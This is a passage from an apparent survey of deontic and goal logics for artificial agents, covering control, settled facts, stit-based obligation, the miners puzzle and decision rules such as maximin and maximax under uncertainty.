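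Control can also be a matter of degree, which the three classes do not allow for. Suppose a heater responds to the robot's signal half the time. If the robot treats the heat as controllable, it will plan as though the signal always worked. If it treats the heat as uncontrollable, it will not send the signal, even though trying might have no downside. A better model would treat sending the signal as controllable and the heat as an uncertain result. The robot would then have to compare actions whose outcomes it cannot predict, which complete-knowledge goals do not cover.

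### Actions that cannot be undone

Boutilier's agent controls an atom if it can make the atom true and can also make it false, so it can undo whatever it does. Cholvy and Garion (2003), in *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents*, object that an agent may be able to sand a door but cannot "unsand" it. They define control separately for an atom and for its negation. An agent controls "the door is sanded" if it can sand an unsanded door and keep a sanded one sanded, but it may still not control "the door is not sanded".

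The agent now treats as fixed only the known or expected facts that it cannot reverse, and looks for the best worlds compatible with them. A proposition is a goal if it holds in all those worlds and the agent can either make it true from the present situation or keep it true.

Suppose a door should have lacquer if it is sanded and no lacquer if it is not. The agent can sand and lacquer the door, and it knows the door is already sanded. Boutilier's rule requires only that the lacquer match the sanding, so the agent could comply by unsanding the door and leaving it unlacquered. Cholvy and Garion treat the sanding as fixed, so their agent must lacquer the door and keep it sanded.

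The last part of that verdict brings back the old result for some facts. "The door is sanded" is on the list only because it is true, the agent can sand doors, and it cannot reverse the sanding. Nothing in the preferences favours a sanded door. By the same definition, an agent that can break vases but not mend them, and knows that a vase is broken, is required to keep it broken. This requirement doesn't change what the agent does, since it could not mend the vase anyway, but it shows that the second half of Boutilier's rule matters as much as the first. His goals must be propositions that the agent can make false as well as true, and Cholvy and Garion drop that condition.

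### When other agents control some of the facts

One agent may be able to change a fact that another cannot. Cholvy and Garion therefore start with the goals of a group, which controls whatever any of its members controls. They assume that all the agents have the same beliefs and that a central authority knows what each agent can do. The authority then has to work out what each agent should do.

Separating what an agent can change from what it cannot requires knowing what all the agents involved intend. Each agent can commit to making something true, commit to not making it true, or leave the matter open. If every agent able to change a fact commits to not changing it, the fact counts as fixed. An agent's goals are the propositions that it can make true or keep true, and that hold in all the best worlds compatible with the irreversible facts and everyone's commitments.

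In one example, two agents share a door. The door should have lacquer and no wallpaper if it is sanded, and wallpaper and no lacquer if it is not. When the door is already sanded, one agent must lacquer it and the other must keep it free of wallpaper, even though neither has committed to anything.

The harder case is an unsanded, bare door. The first agent can apply or remove lacquer, and the second can sand the door and put up or take down paper. Together they could achieve either of the two acceptable results. But if neither commits to anything, neither has an individual goal, because the right finish depends on whether the second agent sands the door. Once the second agent commits to not sanding, it has to put up the paper, and the first has to keep the door unlacquered.

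Cholvy and Garion prove that whenever a single fact of this kind, such as "the door is lacquered", is a goal of the group, at least one member has it as a goal. The guarantee does not extend to a choice between alternatives, as the bare door example shows. The scheme also allows duplicated effort. If two agents can each sand the door and the group needs it sanded, both get the task.

An agent could use its own commitments as an excuse. Arabella might commit herself not to buy a ticket, treat the missing ticket as fixed, and conclude that she must not call. Cholvy and Garion prevent this by requiring commitments to be consistent with the group's goals. In one of their cases, an agent commits itself to sanding the door while its partner commits itself not to lacquer it, and the two have to reconsider. The scheme detects the conflict but does not determine which agent should change its commitment.

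### Fixed facts and decisions in a logic of norms

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) separates fixed facts from decisions in its problem setup. The logic is "doxastic" because it covers what agents believe as well as what is true. It is meant for systems such as autonomous vehicles, which must follow rules that may conflict and know only part of the situation.

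A designer sorts the atoms into those the environment makes true, those it makes false, and those the agent decides. The designer also writes the norms and gives each a weight. A norm applies when its condition is true, and the agent chooses the decision that minimizes the total weight of the norms it breaks. Like Kalala and colleagues, Engesser and Ciabattoni take the norms as given instead of deriving them from goals.

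The thermostat error cannot occur in this system because a decision has no current value. "The car moves right" is neither true nor false until the car chooses. If the present thermostat setting matters as evidence, the designer must enter it as a separate fixed fact, such as "the thermostat was low at eight". The designer can also rule out combinations of decisions, so a planner does not have to discover that two actions are impossible together. Because a norm can require only a single atom or the absence of one, an instruction such as "help X or kill X" cannot arise.

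A norm may still demand something that the agent cannot change. If the agent cannot change the norm's condition either, breaking the norm adds the same penalty to every decision, so it makes no difference to the choice. Feldman's argument for ignoring such obligations holds in this case. When the agent can control the condition, however, the norm can still affect the choice. Suppose the norm is "if the car enters the bus lane, it must have a permit". A car without a permit cannot get one by deciding to, but it can avoid the penalty by staying out of the lane.

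Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example is a car with an emergency vehicle coming up behind it. One norm tells the car to move right when an emergency vehicle approaches and has weight 1. Another forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there and has weight 2. The car correctly believes that the emergency vehicle is coming but does not know whether there is a cyclist. The costs are:

| Decision | No cyclist | Cyclist present |
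|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in place | 1 | 1 |

Given the facts, the best decision is to move right if the road is clear and stay in place if it is not. The car has to choose without knowing which is true. Engesser and Ciabattoni have it assume the worst case, so it stays in place at a cost of 1 rather than risk a cost of 2. When there is no cyclist, staying in place is still the best decision given the car's beliefs, even though moving right would be best given the facts.

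They then reword the norms to depend on what the car believes. The car must move right if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. It must not move right if it has not ruled out a cyclist. The second norm is worded this way because a norm that applied only when the car *believed* a cyclist was there would not stop an unsure car from moving right. With the new norms, staying in place carries no penalty, and it is the best decision given either the car's beliefs or the facts.

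Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two standards always agree under three conditions. The agent's beliefs must be correct. Those beliefs must also settle which norms apply and whether each decision would break them. Finally, every permitted decision must be consistent with the facts. When the norms depend on beliefs in this way, a MaxSAT solver, a standard type of optimisation program, can find the best decision. They report no experiments but plan to build the translation into MaxSAT and test how well it scales.

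The agreement in the car example comes from changing the norms, and the car behaves exactly as before. On a road without a cyclist, it still blocks the emergency vehicle, but this is not a violation under the new norms.

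## Requiring only what could have been otherwise

Boutilier's repair needs a list of what the agent controls. A second family of repairs works without this list. Under these repairs, an agent can be required to make a proposition true only if the proposition could be false.

"Could be false" can mean that events may still go either way, that the agent does not yet know how they will go, or that the proposition is false now. Under some of these meanings, but not all, an agent can be required to keep a locked door locked.

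### Moments, histories and choices

*Stit logic*, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", defines what it means for events to have more than one possible outcome. It represents time as a tree whose points are *moments*, each with one past and possibly several futures. A *history* is a complete path through the tree. The histories that pass through a moment are the ways things might still go from there.

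A claim about the future may be true on one of these histories and false on another. A claim is *settled* at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment. Ordinary facts about the past and present are settled, and so is any future event that nothing can now prevent. A claim can be settled even if no one knows that it is true.

An agent's *choices* at a moment divide the histories through it into groups. By choosing, the agent narrows the future to one group, but usually not to a single history, because other agents are choosing too. Suppose a museum caretaker can leave the back door locked tonight or unlock it, and a burglar may try the door or stay away. Stit logic assumes that agents choose independently, so all four combinations are possible. Their values to the museum are:

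| Caretaker's choice | Burglar tries the door | Burglar stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it locked | 10 | 10 |
| Unlock it | 0 | 9 |

An unlocked door costs a little even on a quiet night, because it lets the heat out.

An agent *sees to it that* A if A is true on every history in the group it chooses. The caretaker sees to it that there is no break-in if he leaves the door locked. If he unlocks the door and the burglar happens to stay away, there is no break-in either, but he has not seen to it.

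*The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) uses □A for "A is settled", ◇A for "A is true on at least one history through this moment" and [i]A for "agent i sees to it that A". So ◇[i]A means agent i has a choice that guarantees A. The paper's models leave out time and use possible worlds instead of histories, but the formulas work the same way.

### Horty's dominance ought

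Horty compares an agent's choices separately for each thing the other agents might do. Let K and K′ be two choices, and let S be the set of histories on which the others act in a particular way. Then K ≤ K′ if, for every such S, no history in K ∩ S is better than any history in K′ ∩ S. K′ *dominates* K if K ≤ K′ but not K′ ≤ K. When the agent has finitely many choices, Horty's rule is:

The agent ought to see to it that A if and only if A is true on every history in every undominated choice

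Leaving the door locked dominates unlocking it because it is better whatever the burglar does. The caretaker therefore ought to see to it that the door stays locked, and he doesn't need to estimate how likely a burglary is.

Dominance differs from a rule that considers only the best outcomes. Suppose no heat escapes, so an unlocked door on a quiet night is also worth 10. One of the best outcomes then has the door unlocked, so the best-outcomes rule would allow the caretaker to unlock it even if he did not know what the burglar would do. Dominance still requires him to leave it locked. But if a delivery raises the value of an unlocked door on a quiet night to 12, neither choice dominates the other. Horty's rule then requires nothing about the door, however likely the burglar is to come.

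### Why settled facts are still required

The proof that refuted the best-outcomes rule also works here, with "settled" in place of "known". If A is settled, it is true on every history that passes through the present moment. Those include every history in an undominated choice, so the agent ought to see to it that A.

If there is bound to be an eclipse tonight, the caretaker ought to see to it that there is one. The phrase "see to it" doesn't rule out this obligation, because [i]A (agent i sees to it that A) is true whenever A is settled, whatever the agent chooses. Logicians call this plain operator *cstit*, after Brian Chellas.

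Even so, Horty's rule improves on the best-outcomes rule because it doesn't turn an agent's forecasts into requirements. The office robot may expect that nobody, itself included, will touch the thermostat before nine. Under the best-outcomes rule, that forecast made a low setting a requirement. But as long as the robot could turn the thermostat up, there are histories on which it does. If rain is settled, those histories are better, so under Horty's rule the robot ought to have the thermostat high by nine.

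### The deliberative operator and its price

The *deliberative* operator, *dstit*, adds the condition that A is false on some history through the moment. Van Berkel and Lyon add the same condition to requirements. Writing ⊗A for "it ought to be the case for the agent that A", they define a deliberative obligation as:

⊗ᵈA if and only if ⊗A and ◇¬A

This removes the eclipse from the caretaker's requirements but keeps the locked door, because there is a history on which he unlocks it. A maintenance requirement remains because it concerns the future. "The door stays locked tonight" can be required because it is not yet settled, while "the door is locked now" is not required because it already is.

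Under Horty's rule, every deliberative requirement is also one the agent can fail to fulfil. If A is false on some history, that history belongs to one of the agent's choices, and that choice does not guarantee A.

The drawback is that requirements are no longer closed under logical consequence. This is true of any rule that requires something, but only what could be false. Suppose such a rule requires A. A entails "A or not A", so closure would make "A or not A" a requirement as well. But "A or not A" cannot be false, so the rule cannot require it.

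Suppose the caretaker broke a vase this morning and ought to sweep up the pieces. "The vase is broken and the pieces are swept up" is a deliberative requirement, because he might leave them lying there. "The vase is broken" follows from it but is already settled, so it is not required. Excluding it does not change what he should do, because only the sweeping is still up to him. But if it were included, someone who read the requirements as separate instructions would find one that seemed to call for a broken vase.

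The condition preserves much of closure. If A is a deliberative requirement and entails B, then B is one too unless B is settled. The condition therefore doesn't exclude "help X or kill X" when an agent ought to help X. The agent could refrain from both, so the disjunction could be false and is still a requirement.

### What "ought implies can" leaves out

The principle "ought implies can" might seem to rule out requirements about eclipses. Van Berkel and Lyon collect ten readings of it from the philosophical literature. Eight of them appear below, with two test cases: an eclipse that is bound to happen, and "there is no break-in".

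| Ought implies | Formula | Allows the eclipse? | Allows "no break-in"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ⊗A → ¬⊗¬A | Yes | Yes |
| Actual possibility | ⊗A → ◇A | Yes | Yes |
| Ability | ⊗A → ◇[i]A | Yes | Yes |
| Violability | ⊗A → ◇¬A | No | Yes |
| Refrainability | ⊗A → ◇[i]¬[i]A | No | Yes |
| Opportunity | ⊗A → (◇A ∧ ◇¬A) | No | Yes |
| Ability and opportunity | ⊗A → (◇[i]A ∧ ◇A ∧ ◇¬A) | No | Yes |
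| Control | ⊗A → (◇[i]A ∧ ◇[i]¬A) | No | No |

The other two readings require only that it *ought* to be possible to fulfil the requirement, or that the agent ought to be able to fulfil it, and neither excludes the eclipse.

Horty's ought already satisfies the ability principle. It still counts the eclipse as required, because every choice guarantees what is going to happen anyway. Excluding the eclipse takes a further condition, that the requirement can go unmet, and the ordinary wording of "ought implies can" does not include it.

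*Ought implies opportunity* is the principle that a proposition can be required only if it could become true and could become false. This principle alone would allow a requirement to win a fair lottery, since winning is possible but not certain. Adding the condition that the agent must be able to make the proposition true rules out this requirement, because no choice guarantees a win.

Under *ought implies control*, a stronger principle, an agent can be required to bring about A only if one of its choices guarantees A and another guarantees the opposite. The caretaker can prevent a break-in by leaving the door locked, but he can't guarantee one by unlocking it, because the burglar may stay away. He is therefore not required to prevent a break-in. Van Berkel and Lyon call the principle "perhaps too strong", and this case supports them. The caretaker is still required to keep the door locked,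 which he controls, so his conduct would be the same. But a museum that wanted to hold him responsible for preventing break-ins would need the weaker principle.

This sense of control is also stricter than Boutilier's, because a single choice has to guarantee the outcome whatever the weather. When the weather is not yet settled, "the thermostat is high exactly when it rains" fails the stit test, although Boutilier's definition counts it as controllable.

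The principles in the table from violability down cannot hold for the plain operator ⊗, because it makes every tautology required and a tautology cannot be false. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore restate these principles for deliberative obligations. For control, they define a stronger kind of deliberative obligation, which replaces the condition ◇¬A with ◇[i]¬A. The principles then hold partly because the definition includes the conditions they state, and van Berkel and Lyon acknowledge that the solution may look ad hoc. Horty's comparison of choices produces the requirements, and the extra condition removes those that are settled facts.

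### "Must" and open alternatives

Linguists have proposed a similar condition on the modal base of "must", which is the set of worlds from which Kratzer's analysis picks the top-ranked ones. Kaufmann (2026) explains in *Priority modality* that for laws, goals and desires, this base usually reflects relevant circumstances rather than someone's knowledge. What a person must do to reach a goal, for example, depends on the facts, whatever the person believes. A base that reflects only settled facts leaves open what the agent might still do, whereas one that reflects everything the agent knows, including forecasts, results in the best-outcomes rule.

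The *diversity condition* requires the modal base to contain some worlds where A is true and some where it is false. It has the same content as the opportunity principle, but linguists treat it as a condition for using "must" properly, so a sentence that fails it is out of place rather than false. The condition rules out Zvolenszky's sentence about Britney Spears, "If she drinks Coke in public, she must drink Coke in public", because the if-clause leaves only worlds where she drinks Coke in public.

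Zvolenszky (2007), in *The Lost Pillar of Deontic Modality*, rejects a condition of this kind, using an example from the linguist Annette Frank. The sentence "If you are seated during flights, you must be seated during flights" has a true reading, because airline rules require passengers to be seated. Frank suggests that the preference for open questions comes from the act of demanding something, not from the nature of obligation. It would be odd to tell a seated passenger to sit down, but the rule applies to that passenger too.

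#### A hidden second modal

Another reply to Zvolenszky adds a hidden "necessarily" to conditionals. On this analysis, "If Britney Spears has tried Vanilla Coke, she has kept it a secret" means that if she has tried it, she has surely kept it a secret. A conditional with "must" therefore has two modals. The hidden one selects the normal worlds where the if-clause is true, and "must" is evaluated at each of these worlds with its own modal base. That base can include worlds where Spears drinks no Coke. If it does, the sentence about having to drink Coke is false, as it should be.

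The same freedom can make the analysis count a true sentence as false. "If she drinks cola in public, she must drink Pepsi" is true, but her contract also allows wheatgrass juice. If the second base includes worlds where she drinks juice, she no longer drinks Pepsi in all the best worlds, and the analysis wrongly makes the sentence false. The base therefore has to keep the if-clause in the cola sentence and drop it in the Coke sentence. Zvolenszky objects that the analysis gives no reason for treating the two sentences differently.

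Frank proposes that the modal base for "must A" always has to leave A open. If A is true throughout the base, Frank adds the most similar worlds where A is false. This reopens only A, whereas Boutilier reopens every fact that the agent can change.

Zvolenszky replies that sometimes, if something is the case, it should be the case. "If the Dalai Lama is angry, then he should be angry" is plausible because he is so even-tempered that he would be angry only with good reason. "Yogi Bear works only if he has to" is plausible because Yogi is so lazy. According to Zvolenszky, Frank's rule makes both sentences false because it adds worlds where the Dalai Lama stays calm and worlds where Yogi doesn't work.

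This objection looks weaker than she suggests. Adding calm worlds makes the sentence false only if one of them is among the best. The most similar calm worlds would presumably contain the same provocation, and if anger is the reasonable response to it, the best worlds are still ones where he is angry. Boutilier's robot reasons this way when it takes a high thermostat setting as evidence that the owner wants it high, then treats the setting as open. Someone using the two-modal analysis can do the same by drawing conclusions from the if-clause before reopening it.

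#### Zvolenszky's verdict

Zvolenszky thinks these sentences further support her conclusion that the best worlds cannot explain "must". She returned to the subject in a talk at the University of Amsterdam's logic institute. In the abstract, in ILLC's *Guest lecture, Zsofia Zvolensky* (2015), she acknowledges that few linguists and philosophers had accepted her conclusion, and argues that the replies using two modals, including one that Kratzer published in 2012, are ad hoc and too narrow. She now objects to one half of the analysis in particular, the step from "A is true in all the selected worlds" to "it must be that A".

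The same step does not hold under the deliberative operator, which makes A a requirement only if A is true on all the best histories and false on some other history. But the operator only adds a second condition about histories, so a planning-based account can adopt it and still derive its requirements from goals.

### Excluding whatever is already true

Some systems for artificial agents use a simpler rule, under which an agent never has as a goal anything it believes to be true. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, build it into a programming language called GOAL. An agent in this language has a set of beliefs and a set of goals. Each goal must be consistent and must not follow from the beliefs. Writing B for belief and G for goal, they obtain the axiom:

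BA → ¬GA

Cohen and Levesque's realism made every belief a goal, whereas GOAL doesn't allow any belief to be a goal. An agent also drops a goal as soon as it believes the goal has been achieved.

The paper's example program is a shopping agent that has to buy two books online. Its goal is "both books are bought", and each purchase is also a goal, because it follows from this one and the agent does not yet believe it has happened. Once the agent has bought the first book, "the first book is bought" is no longer a goal, but "both books are bought", which entails it, still is. This loss of closure is useful because the program looks for any book that the agent has a goal to buy. If the first purchase were still a goal, the agent would buy the same book again.

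The rule fails for the museum door. A GOAL agent that believes the door is locked cannot have the goal that it be locked, so if a courier asks it to open the door, none of its goals gives it a reason to refuse. A programmer could add an instruction to adopt the goal of locking the door whenever the agent no longer believes it is locked. That would get the door locked again, but it would not stop the agent from opening it. De Boer and colleagues describe their goals as achievement goals, so they do not claim to cover this case.

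Adding a time to the goal only partly helps. "The door is locked at midnight" can be a goal at six o'clock if the agent does not yet believe that the door will be locked then. But an agent with a reliable plan for keeping the door locked will normally come to believe that it will be. The agent then has to drop the goal, which was its reason for carrying out the plan.

Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, test whether the goal is actually false, whatever the agent believes. They represent the situation as a causal model, in which equations determine how some variables depend on others, together with a ranking of outcomes. In this logic, "In order that X, it ought to be that Y" is true under three conditions:

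- X is false in the actual state.
- Intervening to make Y true would make X true.
- No other intervention that makes X true has a better result.

In one example, John is overweight and can lose weight by exercising or by taking pills, but the pills have side effects. To lose weight, he ought to exercise. Taking pills would also achieve the goal, but the result would be worse.

In their model, exercise leads to weight loss without delay, so as soon as John exercises, "John loses weight" is true, the first condition fails, and he is no longer required to exercise. The same happens with every action in the logic. If Y is already true, intervening to make it true changes nothing, so if the intervention results in X, X must already be true. The logic can therefore require an agent to start doing something but never to continue.

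The two systems differ when the agent is mistaken. If the caretaker wrongly believes the door is locked, GOAL does not allow him the goal of having it locked. In Yan and He's logic, he ought to lock it because it is unlocked.

### Four cases

The museum provides a case for each kind of fact that has caused trouble:

- The back door is locked and the caretaker expects it to stay locked tonight, though he could unlock it.
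- There will be an eclipse, which nobody can prevent and nobody minds.
- The vase is broken beyond repair, and it would have been better intact.
- The caretaker knows that he will go home without watering the plants, though he could still water them and it would be better if he did.

The table gives each rule's verdict on the proposition at the top of each column. "Opposite required" means the rule requires the proposition to be false.

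| Rule | The door stays locked | There is an eclipse | The vase is broken | The plants get no water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-outcomes rule | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Horty's ought, plain (cstit) | Required | Required | Required | Opposite required |
| Horty's ought, deliberative (dstit) | Required | Not required | Not required | Opposite required |
| Diversity condition, base of known facts | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
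| Diversity condition, base of settled facts | Required | No verdict | No verdict | Opposite required |
| Frank's rule | Required | Not required | Opposite required | Opposite required |
| GOAL | Cannot be a goal | Cannot be a goal | Cannot be a goal | Cannot be a goal, but watering can |
| Yan and He | Cannot be a goal | Cannot be a goal | Cannot be a goal | Cannot be a goal, but watering can |

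Yan and He's models have no dates, so their row treats the eclipse as already true and the plants as not yet watered.

The plant example shows why the difference between known and settled facts matters. The caretaker may be right that he will not water the plants, but he still could. A rule that starts from everything he knows takes his neglect as given. The best-outcomes rule then requires that neglect, and the diversity condition has no alternatives to compare. The rules that start from settled facts require him to water the plants.

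The door is the strongest case against GOAL and Yan and He's logic. They give the same results as the deliberative ought for the eclipse and the vase, but they also exclude the door because it is already locked, just as the vase is already broken. The deliberative ought can distinguish the two because the door might still be opened, while the vase will stay broken whatever the caretaker does.

Frank's rule gives a different answer about the vase because it adds worlds where the vase is intact. Those worlds rank higher, so the rule implies that the vase ought to be in one piece. This is useless as an instruction, since nobody can mend the vase, but it is correct as a judgement that something has gone wrong, which the deliberative ought cannot express. The caretaker may still be required to apologise or pay for the vase, but only if the ranking of the remaining histories favours those actions.

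Relying on settled facts causes a problem when the agent does not know them. Suppose a delivery is due, so an unlocked door on a quiet night is worth 12. Suppose also that the police have already arrested the burglar, but the caretaker has not heard. The burglar stays away on every remaining history, so unlocking the door is better than leaving it locked. Both versions of Horty's ought then require the caretaker to unlock it, even though, for all he knows, the burglar is on his way.

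## What is required when the agent does not know the outcome

Ten miners are trapped in a mine that is about to flood. They are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and their rescuer does not know which. She has enough sandbags to block one shaft. If she blocks the right one, all ten survive. If she blocks the wrong one, all the water runs into the miners' shaft and all ten die. If she blocks neither, the water spreads over both shafts and one miner drowns.

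The philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane used this case in 2010 to argue that what people ought to do depends on the information available. Plausibly, the rescuer ought to block neither shaft, even though she knows that blocking the right one would save one more life.

### How sure the rescuer has to be

Let p be the probability that the miners are in shaft A, and suppose that every life counts equally. The number of survivors is then:

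| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five miners on average, and blocking neither saves nine. If p is the probability that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A saves 10p miners on average, so it is the best action only when p is above 0.9. Blocking B is best only when p is below 0.1.

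The best-outcomes rule does not use these probabilities. In the best worlds compatible with what the rescuer knows, she blocks the shaft where the miners are, so the rule requires her to block that shaft. Boutilier's repaired rule requires the same, because "the miners' shaft is blocked" counts as controllable in his sense even though the rescuer can't tell which choice would make it true.

In *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, Caso blames the way such rules rank worlds. They rank a world where the rescuer blocks shaft A and the miners are in A above one where she blocks A and the miners are in B, although she cannot tell these worlds apart. Caso therefore groups worlds by what the agent does and ranks all the worlds in a group equally. The rescuer now compares three groups, one each for blocking A, blocking B and leaving both shafts open, and the last should rank highest.

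Known facts still count as required after the worlds are grouped. The mine is about to flood in every world in all three groups, so it is about to flood in all the best worlds.

### Why reasoning by cases fails

A simple argument seems to show that the rescuer should block a shaft after all:

1. The miners are in A or in B.
2. If they are in A, she ought to block A.
3. If they are in B, she ought to block B.
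4. So she ought to block A, or she ought to block B.

Each premise sounds right, but the conclusion contradicts the verdict that she ought to block neither. Caso considers ways to resolve this. If "ought" means what is best given all the facts, the argument is sound and the verdict is wrong. But if it means what is best given what the rescuer knows, the second and third premises are false, because the miners' being in A does not make blocking A the best choice for someone who doesn't know they are there.

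Kolodny and MacFarlane accept both the premises and the verdict, but reject the inference from "if C, she ought to do X" and C to "she ought to do X". On their account, people assess a conditional by adding the if-clause to the available information. Once they suppose that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A is best, so the second premise is true. But they assess the conclusion against the original information. On that information, the miners could be in either shaft, so blocking neither is best.

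This step is called detachment. Boutilier rejects it because a further fact may overturn the conclusion, but the problem here is that the rescuer does not know that the condition is true. If she learns that the miners are in A, she is then required to block A.

Reasoning by cases is safer when the same action is best in every case. Pearl accepts a version of this, known as the *sure-thing principle*. If you ought to do A given C, and you ought to do A given not-C, then you ought to do A even if you don't know whether C is true.

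Even this principle causes trouble if an agent is also required to do whatever logically follows from what she is required to do. Blocking A entails blocking one of the shafts, and so does blocking B. She would therefore be required to block one of the shafts wherever the miners are, and by the sure-thing principle she would be required to do so now. Pearl avoids this because he interprets "do A or B" as doing one of the two without settling which. Even if the miners are in A, blocking a shaft without settling which might kill all ten, so it isn't required wherever they are.

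### Relative to the facts or to information

A *fact-relative requirement* depends on everything that is true, whether or not anyone knows it. An *information-relative requirement* depends on some body of information, usually the agent's own. The rescuer has a fact-relative requirement to block the shaft where the miners are and an information-relative requirement to block neither shaft.

Advice and hindsight both support the fact-relative notion. Someone who can see the miners in shaft A can correctly tell the rescuer that she ought to block A. If she learns where they are too late, she may say that she should have blocked A. And while she is deciding what to do, she would rather know which action is best given where the miners are than which is best given her ignorance.

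But the rescuer can't act on a fact-relative requirement if she doesn't know what it is. Caso quotes Kolodny and MacFarlane's complaint that this kind of "ought" seems "useless in deliberation", and limits the complaint to deliberation under uncertainty. Trying to meet the requirement could also be disastrous. The rescuer knows that blocking neither shaft violates it, while blocking one at random gives her an even chance of meeting it. To maximize that chance, she would have to risk ten lives to save one.

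The rescuer can act on an information-relative requirement, and it is a fairer basis for blame. But it raises the question of whose information counts. Caso imagines an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are either but knows more about hydraulics. If the rescuer blocks neither shaft, the water will make shaft A collapse, and the rest of the water will pour into B. If she blocks A, it will hold for longer, and the water will spread evenly. The adviser says, "No, you ought to block shaft A."

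The adviser is contradicting her, so they can't each be talking only about what is best given their own information. The adviser also isn't claiming to know what is best given all the facts. Caso concludes that the relevant information depends on the context and need not belong to the person acting. Anyone who assigns a requirement to an agent therefore has to decide whether it depends on what the agent knows or on what they know themselves.

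### Maximin and maximax

Complete-knowledge goals, which the repaired rule produces, assume that the agent knows every relevant fact it can't control. Boutilier shows what goes wrong without that assumption by taking away everything the agent in his umbrella example knows. It has no idea whether it will rain. The four outcomes rank as before:

| Action | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2nd | 3rd |
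| Leave it at home | 4th (worst) | 1st (best) |

When the agent's knowledge base is empty, the best possible outcome is a dry day without an umbrella, so the rule requires the agent to leave its umbrella at home. If it then rains, the agent gets the worst outcome.

Boutilier considers two decision rules that need only a ranking of outcomes. *Maximin* chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of taking the umbrella ranks third and the worst outcome of leaving it ranks fourth, so a maximin agent takes it. *Maximax* chooses the action with the best possible outcome. Leaving the umbrella can lead to the outcome ranked first, while taking it can lead at best to the one ranked second, so a maximax agent leaves it.

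He calls the results cautious and optimistic goals, and he argues that the optimistic goals are exactly the complete-knowledge goals. If so, an agent that uses the repaired rule without enough knowledge is following maximax. However, his proof covers only goals about the agent's own actions. "Block the right shaft" is a complete-knowledge goal, because it is true in all the best worlds and counts as controllable. But it is not an optimistic goal, because maximax allows the rescuer to block either shaft, and neither choice guarantees that she blocks the right one.

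Maximin gives the plausible verdict when the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, which is to block neither, since that option has the best worst case. But it gives the same verdict when the miners are almost certainly in A, as long as the rescuer can't rule out B. Under maximax, she should block a shaft, and either is acceptable, even if the miners are far more likely to be in one of them. Neither rule can produce the threshold of 0.9, because neither takes account of how likely the miners are to be in each shaft.

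Boutilier suggests that optimism makes sense if a cooperative agent controls the rest of the situation, and caution if an adversary does. Because nature is neither cooperative nor adversarial, he recommends that when several actions have equally good worst outcomes, even a cautious agent should choose one that does well if the worst doesn't happen.

Two other rules he mentions need numerical utilities. Laplace's principle of indifference treats all the possibilities as equally likely, which gives nine expected survivors for blocking neither shaft and five for blocking one. *Minimax regret* selects the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest. Blocking neither shaft falls short by one life wherever the miners are, while blocking one might fall short by ten. Under both rules, the agent should therefore leave both shafts open.

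Maximin can also require a lot of computation. According to Boutilier, an agent can build an optimistic plan by settling one controllable fact at a time, but may have to search every combination of actions to find a cautious one. With ten yes-or-no choices, there are 1,024 combinations. But if some action is certain to lead to the best outcome, every maximin choice is also certain to lead to it, and the two rules no longer conflict.

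Known facts cause no problems under either rule. A goal is whatever follows from all the best courses of action, so rain can't be a goal, but having an umbrella can be, even if the agent already has one. The cautious agent is required to have an umbrella, so if it already has one, it must keep it.

### The cost of trusting a default

Agents usually have default expectations, and the repaired rule requires them to act as if these were certain. Boutilier admits that this can be reckless. His example is a pedestrian who can save five minutes by running across a freeway instead of walking to a crosswalk. The default expectation is that people who run across get to the other side safely, so the rule requires him to run.

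Boutilier works out how much an agent can lose this way. The calculation uses three quantities:

- ε is an upper limit on the probability that the agent's defaults are wrong.
- Δ is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes in the whole ranking.
- δ is the smallest difference in utility between neighbouring ranks.

He assumes that outcomes with the same rank have about the same utility. A *goal set* is a set of actions that achieves all the agent's complete-knowledge goals. Suppose it leads to an outcome with utility u if the defaults hold. If they fail, it leads at worst to the bottom of the ranking. No alternative can do better than u if the defaults hold, and an alternative can at most reach the top if they fail. So:

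- expected utility of the goal set ≥ (1 − ε)u + ε × (lowest utility)
- expected utility of any alternative ≤ (1 − ε)u + ε × (highest utility)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the goal set costs the agent at most εΔ compared with the best action.

There is a stronger result for an alternative that is not a goal set. If the defaults hold, it ends up at least one rank below the goal set, a loss of at least δ. It can therefore beat the goal set by at most εΔ − δ(1 − ε). The goal set is sure to be better if δ(1 − ε) is greater than εΔ, and sure to be no worse if the two are equal.

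Boutilier gives no figures for the freeway, but suppose the pedestrian measures utility in minutes. Crossing safely at a run is worth 5, using the crosswalk is worth 0, and being hit is worth −1,000,000. Then Δ is 1,000,005 and δ is 5. If the chance of being hit is 1 in 10,000, the expected utilities are:

- running: 0.9999 × 5 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −95
- using the crosswalk: 0

Acting on the default loses about 95 minutes on average, just within the bound of εΔ ≈ 100. A default that is right 99.99% of the time is not nearly reliable enough here, because running is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 200,000.

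The miners are a milder case, in which the bound is only slightly too strict. Suppose the rescuer assumes by default that they are in A. The utilities are 10, 9 and 0, so Δ is 10 and δ is 1. The bound guarantees that blocking A is no worse than the alternatives if 1 − ε ≥ 10ε, so the guarantee requires the default to hold with probability at least 10/11, or about 0.909. The true threshold is 0.9.

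Applying these tests requires someone to supply the numbers that Boutilier wanted to do without. A rough comparison may be enough, and an instruction can provide one. Boutilier suggests that if a user tells a robot to run across the street to save three minutes on a coffee run, the robot can infer that running is also worth the risk when a courier deadline is at stake.

### Pearl's comparison with doing nothing

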